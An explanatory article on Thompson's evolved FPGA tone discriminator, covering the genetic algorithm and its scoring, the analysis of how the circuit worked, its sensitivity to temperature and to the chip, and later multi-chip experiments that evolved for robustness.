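# Evolving FPGA circuits that work on several chips and at several temperatures

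## What was the original tone discriminator, and how was it evolved?

In evolutionary electronics, a program generates random circuits, measures how well each one does a given job, copies the better ones with small random changes, and repeats the cycle, often thousands of times. In 1996 Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex used this method to produce a circuit that tells a low audio tone from a high one. He scored every candidate on a real chip instead of in a simulation, and the resulting circuit relied on physical details of that chip that engineers normally avoid relying on. It worked less well on other silicon and at other temperatures. Thompson and his colleague Paul Layzell later tried to evolve more robust circuits by scoring candidates on several chips under different temperatures, supply voltages and other conditions.

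### The chip

A field-programmable gate array, or FPGA, is a chip that leaves the factory without a fixed function. It holds a grid of small cells connected by wires. Each cell can perform one of several simple logic operations, such as outputting a 1 only when both of its inputs are 1. Electronic switches, set by bits in a rewritable memory, determine which operation each cell performs and where its inputs come from. In a simple example from Thompson (1995), two inputs allow 16 different logic functions, so four bits are enough to select one. The values of all these bits make up the chip's configuration, and loading a different configuration turns the same chip into a different circuit.

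Thompson's *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (1996) describes an experiment on a pre-release version of one such chip, the Xilinx XC6216. The chip has 4,096 cells in a 64 by 64 grid, according to Xilinx's data sheet, *XC6200 Field Programmable Gate Arrays* (1997). Each cell has a function unit that can compute any logical function of two inputs or act as a multiplexer, a switch in which one signal selects which of two others passes through. The cell exchanges signals with its neighbours to the north, south, east and west. On each side it can send out either the result of its function unit or a signal that has arrived from one of the other three sides, so it can both compute and carry signals between its neighbours. The chip also has longer wires, spanning 4, 16 or 64 cells, but Thompson did not use them.

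The XC6216 suited a blind search unusually well. A computer can rewrite the chip's memory any number of times, and no configuration can damage the chip, because every internal connection runs one way and so no setting can join two outputs. Thompson could therefore load random bits into it without checking them first.

Thompson confined the search to a corner of 10 by 10 cells, with one input and one output whose positions he fixed beforehand, and set the cells outside it to produce a constant value. The corner's configuration took 1,800 bits, or 18 per cell. Each cell uses 8 bits to choose among four possible sources for each of its four outgoing signals, 6 bits to choose which of four neighbours supplies each of the function unit's three inputs, and 4 bits to choose the function itself. Thompson wrote the bits out cell by cell, left to right along each row and from the bottom row upwards,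 and used the resulting string directly as the genotype, which the algorithm copies and mutates. There are 2^1800 such strings, a number with 542 digits.

### Evolution without a simulator or a clock

In this kind of search, called intrinsic evolution, each candidate is scored by running it on real hardware. The alternative is to score candidates in simulation and build only the winner. Thompson's experiment was also unconstrained, meaning he dropped the rules that digital designers normally follow. Thompson, Harvey and Husbands (1995) had argued for this in *Unconstrained Evolution and Hard Consequences*, and their reasoning depends on what a logic gate physically is.

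A gate is a small amplifier made of a few transistors. Its gain is so high that almost any input drives its output either to the supply voltage, which counts as a 1, or to 0 V, which counts as a 0. Switching between these levels takes time, and the output passes through every voltage in between. A designer can treat the gate as a pure 0-or-1 device only if nothing else in the circuit acts on its output before it has settled. Designers usually ensure this with a clock, a regular timing signal whose ticks determine when the circuit takes in new values. The ticks are far enough apart for every gate to settle between them.

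When a circuit has no clock and a gate's output feeds back to its own input through a few other gates, the gates form a free-running loop. The input can then change again before the output has reached a clean 0 or 1, so what the loop does next depends on intermediate voltages and on the exact delay around it. Because both are continuous quantities, the gates are working as analogue components, even though they were designed to be digital. Designers avoid such loops because the digital model no longer predicts what happens in them.

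Thompson and colleagues thought rules of this kind exist because designers work with an abstract model, so anything the model leaves out must not affect the finished circuit. An algorithm that only measures real circuits doesn't rely on such a model, so it can use whatever the silicon does. This is a good argument about what a search might find, but it doesn't establish whether the resulting circuit will work anywhere else.

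### The task and the score

The circuit had to distinguish square waves of 1 kHz and 10 kHz, holding its output steady at 5 V for one tone and 0 V for the other. The actual frequencies were 1.042 and 10.416 kHz, which were easier for the electronics to generate. Thompson meant it as a first step towards pattern recognition and signal processing, though he pointed out that a similar circuit could decode data sent over a telephone line as changes in frequency.

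Thompson did not give the circuit a clock, which would have made the task trivial by letting it count ticks during each cycle of the input. He also ruled out an external resistor and capacitor, which would have worked too. The circuit had to measure time using cells that respond in less than 5 nanoseconds, while one cycle of the slower tone lasts a millisecond, some 200,000 times as long. In their 1995 paper, Thompson and colleagues had asked whether fast components could be assembled into something slow without an external timing signal or large capacitors, and the tone task tested this on a real chip. According to Thompson, many people thought it could not be done.

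A desktop PC ran the search. For each candidate it reset the chip, to clear out anything the previous circuit had left behind, and loaded the 1,800 bits. A tone generator then played ten tones of 500 milliseconds each, five at either frequency, with no gaps and in a fresh random order every time. During each tone an analogue integrator, a circuit that accumulates voltage over time, summed the output, so that its final reading reflected the average output voltage for that tone. From the ten readings the PC computed the fitness:

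fitness = (1/10) × | k₁ × (sum of iₜ over S₁) − k₂ × (sum of iₜ over S₁₀) |

Here t numbers the ten tones and iₜ is the integrator's reading at the end of tone t. S₁ is the set of five 1 kHz tones and S₁₀ the set of five 10 kHz tones. The constants k₁ and k₂ are 1/30730.746 and 1/30527.973. A circuit scores higher the more its average output differs between the two tones. Because of the absolute value (the vertical bars), it doesn't matter which tone gets the high output.

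The constants have unusual values because they correct for a bias in the integrator. A circuit that simply connects its input to its output should score zero, because a square wave is high half the time whatever its frequency, and so the average output should be the same for both tones. In practice the integrator responded slightly differently to the two frequencies, by about 0.7 per cent judging from the ratio of the constants. With both constants set to 1, this bias gave the circuit a small score, and the search got stuck on it permanently. Thompson found by measurement the values that reduced the circuit's score to zero.

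Averaging the output also mattered. His earlier attempts, which looked only at whether the output was above or below the threshold between 0 and 1, failed. An average gives some credit to a circuit whose output is high slightly more often for one tone than for the other. Without that credit, the algorithm has no partial successes to select and improve.

### The genetic algorithm

The search began with 50 random strings. After scoring all 50 on the chip, the PC copied the best one unchanged into the next generation and filled the other 49 places with offspring. It picked parents by rank, so the top string had on average twice as many offspring as the string in the middle of the ranking, however large or small its lead. With probability 0.7, the PC applied crossover to a pair of parents, cutting both strings at the same random point and joining the first part of one to the second part of the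 other. It then flipped each bit of the new string with a small probability, set to give an average of 2.7 mutations per string. Once the new generation was complete, the PC scored it and repeated the process. Thompson ran the search for 5,000 generations, or about 250,000 evaluations of five seconds each, which took two to three weeks.

Thompson used a rate of 2.7 mutations per string, or 0.0015 per bit, which he based on Inman Harvey's theory, the Species Adaptation Genetic Algorithm, and a little trial and error. Most users of genetic algorithms at the time set a fixed rate per bit, such as 0.01 or 0.001, regardless of the string's length. At 0.01, a string of 1,800 bits would have 18 mutations per generation.

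The theory borrows a result from the study of molecular evolution. Selection keeps a population gathered around its best string while mutation scatters it, and above a critical rate mutation wins and the population loses what it has gained. For a very large population without crossover the critical rate per bit is

m = ln(σ) / l

where l is the length of the string and σ is the factor by which selection favours the best string over the rest. Because σ enters only through its logarithm, it hardly matters that nobody knows it exactly: values from 2 to 20 give limits between 0.7 and 3 mutations per string. Thompson and colleagues reasoned that crossover allows a somewhat higher rate, since it can produce offspring free of a parent's harmful mutation. So do bits that have no effect on the circuit, because mutations there cost nothing. They recommended between 1 and 5 per string. The program treated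 every bit independently, so the actual number varied, and roughly one new string in fifteen escaped mutation altogether.

Thompson departed from their advice on one point by keeping the rule that always preserves the best string. They had warned against relying on it because noisy measurements make it uncertain which string is best, but it evidently did not ruin the experiment.

The population also behaved as Harvey's theory predicts. The 50 strings had become genetically similar before fitness began to rise. Harvey regards a converged population like this as a species that continues to explore by mutation from wherever it is, whereas the usual view of genetic algorithms is that it has more or less finished searching.

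### The run, generation by generation

Thompson used an oscilloscope on the output pin to watch the best circuit of each period. The best circuit in the first, random generation put out a constant 5 V whatever the input, and scored slightly above zero only because of noise. By generation 220, the best circuit more or less copied its input, but during the high half of each wave its output voltage rippled slightly below the normal high level. The ripple was faster than the chip can switch between 0 and 1, and the digital model of the gates cannot describe it.

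By generation 650 the output stayed high for the 1 kHz tone except for occasional dips, but it still copied the 10 kHz tone. By generation 1,100 the response to the 1 kHz tone was almost perfect, but this was later lost. At generation 1,400 the best circuit's output was mostly high for one tone and mostly low for the other, with very strange waveforms, and this version led to the final design. Thompson remarked that the waveforms at generation 2,550 would look absurd to a digital designer. By generation 2,800 the polarity had reversed, with the output low for 1 kHz and high for 10 kHz, and the only visible fault was some rapid glitching on the 10 kHz tone.

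The photograph from generation 3,500 shows the behaviour Thompson wanted. The output still had occasional spikes, too rare to show up in the picture, and the last of them disappeared at around generation 4,100. Nothing observable changed after that. Thompson took the best circuit of generation 5,000 as the final one. Its output switched cleanly between 0 V and 5 V when the tone changed, with no delay that he could see.

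### Which cells did the work

The wiring diagram of the final circuit is a tangle of feedback paths with no recognisable modules. Thompson first traced every route through wires and function units that could reach the output, and discarded everything else. This removed about half of the cells and wires, but did not show which of the remaining cells mattered, because a cell can have a path to the output and still contribute nothing.

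Thompson tested the cells by clamping them, which means forcing a cell's function unit to output a constant 0 or 1. Each function unit contains a flip-flop, a one-bit memory that the experiment had not yet used. Xilinx had provided a protected mode in which only the outside computer can change the stored bit. Thompson switched a cell's output to this bit, which cut the cell's logic out of the circuit. A program picked a cell at random, clamped it to a random value and measured the fitness again, for longer than during the evolutionary run, to catch small losses. If the fitness dropped, the program released the cell; if not, it left the cell clamped and tried another. Repeating this many times built up the largest set of cells that could all be clamped at once without affecting the circuit's behaviour.

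The procedure's one weakness was that some cells in the top left corner had too little influence to test individually. Clamping any one of them made no measurable difference, although clamping all of them clearly did. For these cells, Thompson went back to the oscilloscope and watched it for minutes at a time after each new clamp, looking for stray spikes.

Thirty-two cells were left by Thompson's own count, though popular accounts sometimes give 37. Algorithms of this type can drift, under some conditions, towards circuits that most mutations leave unharmed, and he suspected that this had kept the number small. The fewer cells a circuit depends on, the fewer mutations can hurt it. Each new string had 2.7 mutations on average, and with 32 of the 100 cells in use, a rough estimate is that only about one of them would have fallen on a working cell.

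The earlier tracing had excluded a few of those 32 cells because no wire led from them, directly or through other cells, to the output. Clamping them still degraded the circuit. The effects were slight for the cells in the top left corner: stray pulses, or a short delay before the output responded to a change of tone. But freezing the result of one bottom-right cell's function unit severely impaired the discriminator, even though none of the cell's neighbours used that result. Two working connections did pass through the same cell. Thompson concluded that these cells must be affecting their immediate surroundings by some means other than the normal wiring, and suggested the shared power supply or electromagnetic coupling as possible routes. The clamping test could not show which route was responsible, but it did show that the circuit diagram was incomplete and that the missing part lay in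 the physics of that particular patch of silicon.

The search could not distinguish such local effects from behaviour that any XC6216 would share. All of the quarter of a million scores that shaped the circuit came from the same hundred cells in one corner of one chip, in one laboratory, at whatever temperature the chip happened to be.

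## How did the circuit fail when the temperature, position or chip changed?

The evolutionary run used only two frequencies, so Thompson next tried the finished circuit on others. He fed it square waves from 31.25 kHz down to 0.625 kHz and recorded its average output over five seconds at each frequency. The chip's case was at 31.2 °C, roughly the same as during the run, when its temperature had varied by about 5 °C either way. The output stayed at 5 V above 4.5 kHz and at 0 V below 1.6 kHz. In between, it switched rapidly back and forth, spending more time at 0 V as the frequency fell.

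The circuit had room for some drift in either direction, but less on the side of the low tone. The 5 V region ended at a period (the length of one cycle of the wave) of 0.222 ms (4.5 kHz), and the 0 V region began at 0.625 ms (1.6 kHz). The high test tone had a period of 0.096 ms, so the edge of the 5 V region could move towards it by a factor of 0.222/0.096, or 2.3, before the circuit started to get that tone wrong. The low tone had a period of 0.960 ms, so the edge of the 0 V region could move towards it by a factor of 0.960/0.625, or 1.5.

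### Heating and cooling the chip

The circuit's whole response curve shifted when the temperature changed. Thompson heated the chip by putting a 60-watt light bulb near it, which brought the case to 43.0 °C. The curve moved towards shorter periods, and the output for the high tone, which should have stayed at 5 V, dropped to 0 V for a small fraction of the time. To cool the chip, he opened all the laboratory windows on a cool, breezy evening, and the case reached 23.5 °C. This moved the curve towards longer periods, and brief pulses to 5 V interrupted what should have been a steady 0 V output for the low tone.

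These failures were mild. An output that averages slightly less than 5 V for one tone and 0 V for the other still separates the two easily, and Thompson's fitness formula would have given such a circuit a score close to the maximum. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers in the field, describes the circuit as working only in the specific temperature conditions of the lab, which is a stronger claim than Thompson's measurements support. He found that it worked perfectly over the whole 10 °C range to which it was exposed during the run. Since it was imperfect at both 23.5 and 43.0 °C, the range of perfect operation must have been less than 19.5 °C wide. That is still narrow for electronics, and a warm summer or an unheated room could plausibly have taken the chip outside it.

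Thompson and Layzell later pointed out that a conventional digital circuit usually behaves the same as the temperature changes, until it nears its thermal limit and fails abruptly. This is mostly because its clock gives the gates time to settle even if they have become a little slower. The tone discriminator had no clock, so any change in its internal timing shifted the frequencies it could tell apart.

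The circuit's timing changed by more than 5 per cent per degree during both warming and cooling. Warming by 11.8 °C, to 43.0 °C, moved the edge of the 5 V region from 0.222 ms to below 0.096 ms, shortening it by a factor of more than 2.3. Cooling by 7.7 °C, to 23.5 °C, moved the edge of the 0 V region from 0.625 ms to above 0.960 ms, a factor of more than 1.5.

Thompson was not surprised that the circuit drifted, because its only time reference was the natural behaviour of its components. He noted that resistance, capacitance and propagation delay (the time a cell takes to pass on a change at its input) all depend on temperature. Changes in propagation delay, however, explain the measured drift poorly. *A 26 ps RMS time-to-digital converter core for Spartan-6 FPGAs* (2013) describes an experiment that slowly heated a later FPGA by 15 °C while measuring ring oscillators, loops of gates that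 run more slowly as the delay around them grows. Their frequency fell by about 1.3 per cent, or less than 0.1 per cent per degree. The XC6216 was an older design and may have been several times more sensitive to temperature, but the discriminator's timing drifted more than fifty times as fast as the oscillators' frequency.

The hot circuit also began to give its low-tone response to a wave with a period of only 0.096 ms, which is the opposite of the drift that slower gates would cause. If gates slow down as they warm, a timer that adds up gate delays should run slow when hot and need a longer period before it gives that response. Something other than ordinary gate delay was probably setting the threshold.

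### Moving the circuit

Thompson also wanted to know whether the circuit depended on the particular piece of silicon it evolved on. No two chips, or parts of one chip, have exactly the same delays and capacitances. In the Spartan-6 experiment, for example, two ring oscillators in different places on the same chip ran at slightly different frequencies throughout, probably because of differences in manufacture, wiring, or both.

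Thompson loaded each of the 50 strings from generation 5,000 into a completely different 10 by 10 region of the same chip. The string that had been fittest in the original corner lost about 7 per cent of its fitness, but another string came within 0.1 per cent of a perfect score. He then continued the search in the new region, and after 100 generations it had recovered perfect performance. At 50 candidates per generation and five seconds per candidate, that is about seven hours of testing, compared with two to three weeks for the original run.

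He then moved the new population back to the original corner, and much the same thing happened. The string that had become the best in the new region lost some fitness, while another performed perfectly.

This result is encouraging for anyone who can keep a population of circuits and test them all on each new chip. The 50 strings were close relatives, so small genetic differences were evidently enough to compensate for a change of position. It's less encouraging for an engineer who wants to load one configuration everywhere, because the best circuit in one region was not the best in the other, and Thompson did not report any string that was perfect in both. The test was also an easy one, because the two regions were on the same chip and therefore shared a production batch and a power supply.

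In a harder test, reported in 1999, Thompson and Layzell loaded the final configuration onto a second XC6216 that was nominally identical to the first but had played no part in the evolution. The circuit performed worse on the second chip. They did not say by how much, so we can't tell whether changing the chip reduced performance more than changing the position, which reduced it by 7 per cent.

### How the circuit told the tones apart

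In the same 1999 work, Thompson and Layzell mainly tried to find out how the circuit functioned, and they had a practical reason. The search had judged each candidate on five seconds of behaviour, but even a simple system with feedback can run normally for a long time and then suddenly behave differently. Five-second tests would almost never catch such a fault, but understanding the circuit might rule it out.

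They first treated every cell as if it were an ordinary logic gate and redrew the configuration as a logic diagram, which fell into three parts, labelled A, B and C. The diagram contained several free-running loops, so they did not expect it to describe the circuit completely, but it was still very useful. Many of the gates were of types such as AND and OR, where one input can settle the output regardless of the others. For example, an AND gate outputs 0 whenever one of its inputs is 0. Whenever the signal entering the circuit was high, a cascade of such gates broke every loop in A and B. Within 20 nanoseconds, all the gates in these two parts reached fixed values, which they kept until the input went low again.

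Part C supplied the circuit's output. While B was static, a multiplexer in C selected its own output, which returned to it after about 9 nanoseconds with no net inversion. Such a loop can oscillate briefly, but its most stable behaviour is to hold its current value. The loop therefore worked as a one-bit memory and kept the output steady even while other parts of the circuit were oscillating.

Thompson and Layzell had already noticed that the output changed only when the input fell from high to low. They now tried single pulses instead of continuous tones, and the circuit responded correctly to these too, although the search had never required it to. A 50-microsecond high pulse, matching the high half of a 10 kHz wave, set the output high, and further short pulses left it high. A single 500-microsecond pulse, matching the high half of the 1 kHz wave, switched it low. The length of the low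 intervals made no difference, and 200 nanoseconds of low input on either side of a pulse was enough. The circuit was measuring how long its input stayed high, and its output reached the right level within 200 nanoseconds of the end of the pulse.

The circuit's output depends on the length of the pulse, which is very hard to reconcile with the logic diagram. According to the diagram, all activity stops within a few tens of nanoseconds of the start of a pulse, and the circuit then does not change for the remaining 50 or 500 microseconds. Every gate should therefore be in the same state when the pulse ends, whether the pulse was long or short.

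### The search for hidden activity

Thompson and Layzell tested the natural explanation, that the circuit was not really still, by looking for activity in several independent ways. They measured the chip's power consumption, which rises when voltages inside the chip are changing, and found that it returned to its resting level during the pulse. They also routed internal signals to an outside pin, one at a time. This sometimes altered the circuit's behaviour or stopped it from working, because an extra connection changes the delays and the electrical load. But they observed at least one signal from every loop while the circuit could still distinguish pulses, and none of these signals showed activity during a pulse.

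Extremely short spikes might still have been circulating around a loop and dying out before they reached the pin. To check, Thompson and Layzell designed a small detector by hand, essentially a flip-flop made from two FPGA cells, which a passing spike would trip. They reasoned that any spike strong enough to keep circulating for tens of microseconds should have been strong enough to trip it. The detector did not trip in any of the loops.

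They also tried to reproduce the behaviour outside the FPGA. They simulated the circuit in PSPICE, a standard program for modelling electronics, and tried many values for the delays and for the parasitic capacitances, the small unintended capacitances between neighbouring pieces of metal and silicon. The simulated circuit never discriminated between the pulses, though its activity also stopped within a few tens of nanoseconds. Then they built the circuit from separate multiplexer chips, copying the way the FPGA makes its gates and the relative delays between them. This version did not work either, and it too was inactive during the pulse.

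Together, these results strongly suggest that the timing relied on some physical property of the FPGA that the logic diagram leaves out. The failed simulation alone would have been weak evidence, because a simulation includes only the effects that someone has thought to include. But the circuit made from separate chips had real analogue behaviour, and it failed too. Because it differed from the original in several ways, including size, wiring and stray capacitance, its failure could not show which property was responsible.

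### What remained unexplained

Thompson and Layzell learned more by going back through the evolutionary run to the first circuit that had responded to frequency at all. Its output stayed low during a high pulse, then oscillated at one of two frequencies, depending on how long the pulse had been. Its immediate predecessor always oscillated at the lower of the two. The two circuits had the same logic diagram. The mutations had changed only details such as where a cell got an input that its function ignored. Such a change doesn't affect the logic, but on the chip it switches a different signal into the cell, and this was apparently enough for the search to start making progress on the task.

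The final circuit contained similar oscillations in part A. When the input went low and released the loops, A began to oscillate in one of two ways, depending on the length of the pulse that had just ended. Parts B and C used the difference in the first 100 nanoseconds to set the output high or low. Thompson and Layzell understood this stage well and could reproduce it in simulation, but they could not explain how the length of the pulse affected A's starting condition.

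They ruled out most of the possible explanations for the slow timing, including spikes circulating during the pulse. They found no oscillations during the pulse, which excluded a beat between two fast oscillations of nearly equal frequency, an obvious way to get slow timing from fast components. They also excluded metastability, in which a gate hovers between 0 and 1 for a while before settling, and the chip's slow warming and cooling from its own activity. Their remaining guess was that an unknown parasitic capacitance slowly charged or discharged during the pulse, but they could not be sure.

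The temperature measurements are compatible with that guess. As a rule of thumb, the leakage current through a silicon junction roughly doubles for every 10 °C of warming. If the circuit timed a pulse by letting a small charge leak away, it would reach its threshold sooner when hot, and a shorter pulse would produce the response meant for a long one. The response curve did move in that direction, and by about the expected amount, a factor of slightly more than 2.3 for 11.8 °C. But Thompson took readings at only three temperatures, and a match with a rule of thumb doesn't show that leakage was the cause.

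The analysis was more successful with the cells that had no wire leading to the output but still affected it when Thompson clamped them. They all lay beside or on the paths that carried signals from A to B and C. The delays on those paths were critical, and altering them in the simulation produced much the same faults as clamping the cells. The cells were evidently fine-tuning the delays of their neighbours. This also suggests why moving the circuit to another region or chip could impair it, since the same paths would have slightly different delays there.

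Thompson and Layzell considered sporadic long-term faults highly unlikely. Each high half-cycle forced all the gates into the same fixed state, so an error could not build up in the loops from one cycle to the next. This argument is good for the gates but weaker for the unidentified effect, because nobody can predict how an unknown property of the silicon will change as the chip ages.

### A hint that evolution could produce tolerance

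Despite these failures, Thompson saw in the temperature results some hope for a circuit that works on every chip. The final circuit worked perfectly over the roughly 10 °C range that the chip had gone through during the two to three weeks of the run, perhaps because the laboratory had warmed and cooled while the circuit evolved.

The timing of the tests could explain this. Testing a generation took about four minutes, so all 50 candidates competed at nearly the same temperature, and a circuit that worked only at that temperature would have had no immediate disadvantage. But the search went through about 350 generations a day, so a family of circuits that did well only on a cool night would have done worse than others the following afternoon. Over several days, the survivors should have been those that worked in both conditions.

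But the temperature results are weak evidence for this. Thompson reported them only for the final circuit, so we can't tell whether it tolerated temperature changes better than its ancestors did. The task also left a wide margin for error, because the circuit only had to keep its threshold between two tones whose frequencies differed by a factor of ten.

The final circuit's timing drifted rapidly, but the circuit tolerated a change of 5 °C in either direction because its threshold lay far enough from both tones. The response curves leave room for the simpler explanation that the search might have put the threshold there even without any variation in temperature, because noise causes more mistakes in circuits with a threshold close to either tone. To test this, Thompson would have needed a second run of the same length with the chip held at a constant temperature, but he had only one run,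 in a room whose temperature he had not controlled.

Still, the circuit had worked at the temperatures it was exposed to during evolution, and adapting it to a new region of the chip had taken only 100 generations. Because of these two results, Thompson proposed scoring every candidate on several chips at once, under deliberately different conditions, though he warned that success was not certain.

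## How do you score one circuit on several chips and in several conditions?

Thompson thought the fragile circuit had adapted too closely to the exact conditions under which he scored it, so he proposed varying, during scoring, everything that the finished circuit must not depend on. A genetic algorithm keeps whatever raises the score, so the circuit can come to rely on any property that stays stable for long enough. In the original run, these properties included the delays and stray capacitances of a hundred particular cells, the voltage of one power supply and the electrical load of one integrator.

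If every candidate has to run on both a hot chip and a cold one before it gets a score, a circuit that works only in the cold is at an immediate disadvantage. The laboratory's temperature had drifted too slowly to have this effect. Testing some candidates hot and others cold would be unfair, because a poor circuit on an easy chip could then beat a good circuit on a difficult one.

Engineers usually get this protection from design rules instead. *On Evolvable Hardware*, a review by Gordon and Bentley, distinguishes two ways to make an evolved circuit work beyond the cases used to score it. The experimenter can restrict the search to kinds of circuit already known to be robust, or can reward robust behaviour and let the search discover which circuits have it. Researchers at the Electrotechnical Laboratory in Tsukuba, Japan, restricted the search when evolving circuits for a small programmable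 chip that would wear out after roughly 10,000 rewrites. They scored circuits in a logic simulator and banned feedback, so that no circuit could rely on the exact delay of a gate. The winning circuits produced the same outputs on real chips as in simulation, after a short physical delay.

That ban would have made the tone task impossible, at least for cells that behave as ordinary logic gates. Without feedback, a signal can pass through each function unit and each outgoing switch at most once. The 10 by 10 corner has 100 function units and 400 such switches. At less than 5 nanoseconds each, the longest possible route would take less than 2.5 microseconds, so the output could depend only on the last 2.5 microseconds of input. The high half of the faster tone lasts about 50 microseconds. For most of that time, the recent input would be all high, as it is during the high half of the slower tone,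 so the circuit could not tell the tones apart. Thompson therefore had to allow loops and reward robustness instead.

### The plan and the apparatus

In 1996, Thompson planned to use about ten XC6216 chips from separate production batches, so that they would differ from one another as much as possible. He intended to hold them at different temperatures with Peltier heat pumps, which can heat or cool a chip depending on the direction of the current, and to run them at different supply voltages within the permitted range. Every candidate circuit would run on all the chips and receive a score for how well it performed across the whole set.

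Thompson pointed out that the extra chips need not slow the search, because they can all run at the same time. Testing each candidate on ten chips in turn would have made a run like the original take nearly five months.

He built a smaller version, the Evolvatron, for the work he reported in *On the Automatic Design of Robust Electronics Through Artificial Evolution* (1998). According to Gordon and Bentley, it used five FPGAs. Thompson first drew up an operational envelope, the stated range of conditions over which the circuit would have to work. He built it from seven factors that affected the performance of the original tone discriminator:

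- temperature
- power supply
- variations in fabrication
- packaging
- electronic surroundings
- the load on the output
- the circuit's position on the array.

Several of these would hardly concern the designer of a conventional digital circuit who stayed within the manufacturer's limits. The package (the case and pins around the silicon) affects how easily heat escapes, and its leads add small inductances and capacitances. The output load is whatever the circuit has to drive. A heavier load slows the last stage and draws more current through the chip's power wiring, which Thompson already suspected of carrying signals between cells that had no ordinary connection.

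Thompson kept the five chips at the limits of the envelope instead of spreading them evenly through it. If a circuit's behaviour shifts steadily as conditions change, a circuit that works at both extremes should also work in between, so testing at the limits makes good use of a few chips. The original discriminator's response to temperature suggested such a steady shift, since its curve moved one way with heating and the other way with cooling. But a circuit with free-running loops can also switch abruptly from one pattern of oscillation to another, and this may happen well inside the envelope.

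Thompson started the five-chip search from the final population of the original experiment, which already discriminated between the tones on one chip, rather than from random strings. Most random circuits would have scored about zero on every chip, so starting with evolved circuits gave selection differences in score to act on from the first generation. The search therefore also began among close relatives of a circuit known to depend on one particular chip. Gordon and Bentley don't say which temperature went with which voltage, package or load on each chip.

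Thompson and Layzell used four chips in a later experiment, reported in *Evolution of Robustness in an Electronics Design* (2000). According to *Aplicação de algoritmos evolutivos em circuitos eletrônicos* (Silva and Floriano, 2009), a student report on that experiment, the four XC6216s differed in manufacturer, temperature, power supply and the interface through which the computer loaded them, among other things. The circuit again occupied 10 by 10 cells, but in a different region of the array on each chip. All four chips received the same 6 MHz clock signal, which a circuit could use or ignore.

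The search algorithm was simpler than before. It kept a single circuit instead of a population of 50 and tested altered copies of it. Three times per copy, the program picked one of the 100 cells at random, then one of the ten multiplexers that set the cell's function and connections, and switched that multiplexer to a different input. Some of the chips received their configuration through a slow serial interface, one bit at a time. Reloading the whole circuit for every test would have held up the other chips, so the computer rewrote only the parts that had changed.

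### Turning several scores into one

Testing a circuit on several chips gives it several scores, but the algorithm needs one score to decide which circuit to keep. In his original proposal, Thompson said only that the score would reflect performance under all the conditions. Gordon and Bentley do not say how Thompson combined the five scores in 1998. Silva and Floriano give the full calculation for the four-chip experiment.

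The tones lasted 100 milliseconds each, a fifth of their length in the original run, and came in random order with equal numbers of each frequency. Every chip had its own integrator to average its output voltage over each tone. The score on chip c was

E(c) = (1/2T) × | sum of i(c,t) over S₁ − sum of i(c,t) over S₁₀ | − P(c)

where T is the number of tones, i(c,t) is the reading of chip c's integrator at the end of tone t, and S₁ and S₁₀ are the sets of 1 kHz and 10 kHz tones, as before. The fitness of the circuit was its score on whichever chip it did worst on:

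F = the smallest of E(1), E(2), E(3) and E(4)

The term P(c) is a penalty for an output that flickers. A counter on each chip recorded how many times the output fell from high to low during a tone, up to a maximum of 255. If R(c,t) is that count, then

P(c) = w × (1/2T) × sum over all tones of max(R(c,t) − 1, 0)

One fall per tone carries no penalty, because even a perfect circuit has to switch when the tone changes. A circuit that copied its input would fall 100 times during a 1 kHz tone and 1,000 times during a 10 kHz tone, which the counter would record as 255. Averaging the voltage alone can miss extra falls, because a few very short spikes hardly change the average. Those spikes could still easily disrupt whatever the circuit is connected to.

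The weight w started at zero, so the penalty had no effect at first. This was probably wise, because in the original run the ancestors of the successful circuit produced very untidy waveforms for more than a thousand generations. Penalizing flickering from the start might have eliminated those ancestors.

Using a circuit's worst score instead of its average strongly affects which circuits survive. In an invented example with five chips and scores from 0 to 1, a specialist scores 1 on four chips and 0 on the fifth, while a generalist scores 0.75 on all five. The specialist wins on the mean, by 0.80 to 0.75, but loses on the minimum, by 0 to 0.75.

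The mean and the minimum both give the maximum score only to a circuit that is perfect on every chip, but they differ in which imperfect circuits the search keeps along the way. With the mean, the search may settle on the specialist and then have to find a mutation that makes the circuit work on the fifth chip without making it worse on the other four. With the minimum, a search that has a choice between the two keeps the generalist and tries to improve it.

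But the minimum also discards information. Suppose a circuit fails on all five chips, and a mutation makes it work on four of them. The mean rises from 0 to 0.80, but the minimum stays at 0 despite the large improvement. Thompson's first attempts at the tone task had failed for a similar reason. The four-chip experiment reduced this problem by starting from a circuit, found by random search, that already did better than a trivial one. According to Silva and Floriano, the method also relied on mutations that bring no immediate gain but make large changes possible later. If an altered copy can replace its parent when their scores are equal, an improvement on one of the better chips can survive even though the minimum hasn't changed. A deterioration on one of those chips can also survive, as long as the chip doesn't become the new worst.

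The minimum is also more sensitive to noise than the mean. Suppose, in another invented example, that a circuit's true score is 0.75 on each of four chips, and that each measurement has an independent, normally distributed random error with a standard deviation of 0.02. The mean of the four measurements is correct on average and has a standard deviation of 0.01. The minimum is about 0.02 too low on average, because it selects the measurement with the lowest error, and its standard deviation is about 0.014. The bias matters little when it is the same for every candidate, but the extra scatter makes it harder to detect the small improvements that the search depends on. Reducing the scatter to that of the mean would take about twice as many test tones.

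A weighted average of the mean and the minimum is a possible compromise. In the example with five chips, the generalist wins if the minimum has more than 6.25 per cent of the weight. Equal weights would strongly favour the generalist (0.75 against 0.40) and would still reward a circuit for going from no working chips to four.

Like the original formula, the one Silva and Floriano give produces the same score whichever tone gets the high output, and it scores each chip separately. This was harmless with one chip. With four, a circuit that gave a high output for 1 kHz on three chips and for 10 kHz on the fourth could score perfectly on all of them, but nobody would know what its output meant on a new chip. Such a circuit may be unlikely, since the same configuration would have to respond in opposite ways on different chips. Still, a stricter formula would add up the signed differences across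 chips before dropping the sign, or fix in advance which tone should get the high output.

### The combinations nobody tests

Thompson's main doubt about the plan was that he could not expose the evolving circuits to every combination of conditions. Five chips, three temperatures and three voltages make 45 combinations. Five fixed stations, each holding one chip at one temperature and one voltage, test only five of these, or 11 per cent, and can't cover all nine pairings of temperature and voltage. If each of the seven factors in the 1998 envelope had just two extremes, there would be 128 combinations to test.

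Testing every candidate in all 45 combinations was impractical for a search as long as the original run. At five seconds per test, each candidate would take nearly four minutes, and 250,000 candidates would take about 21 months. Running five chips in parallel would reduce this to a little over four months, but each chip would also have to change temperature repeatedly for every candidate. Heating or cooling a chip takes much longer than playing it a few tones, which is a good practical reason to keep each chip at a fixed setting.

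Fixed settings make it impossible to separate the effects of different factors. If chip A is always hot and chip B always cold, a difference in their scores could come from the chip or the temperature. In the four-chip experiment, each chip also used its own region of the array, so the effect of position couldn't be separated from the effect of the chip.

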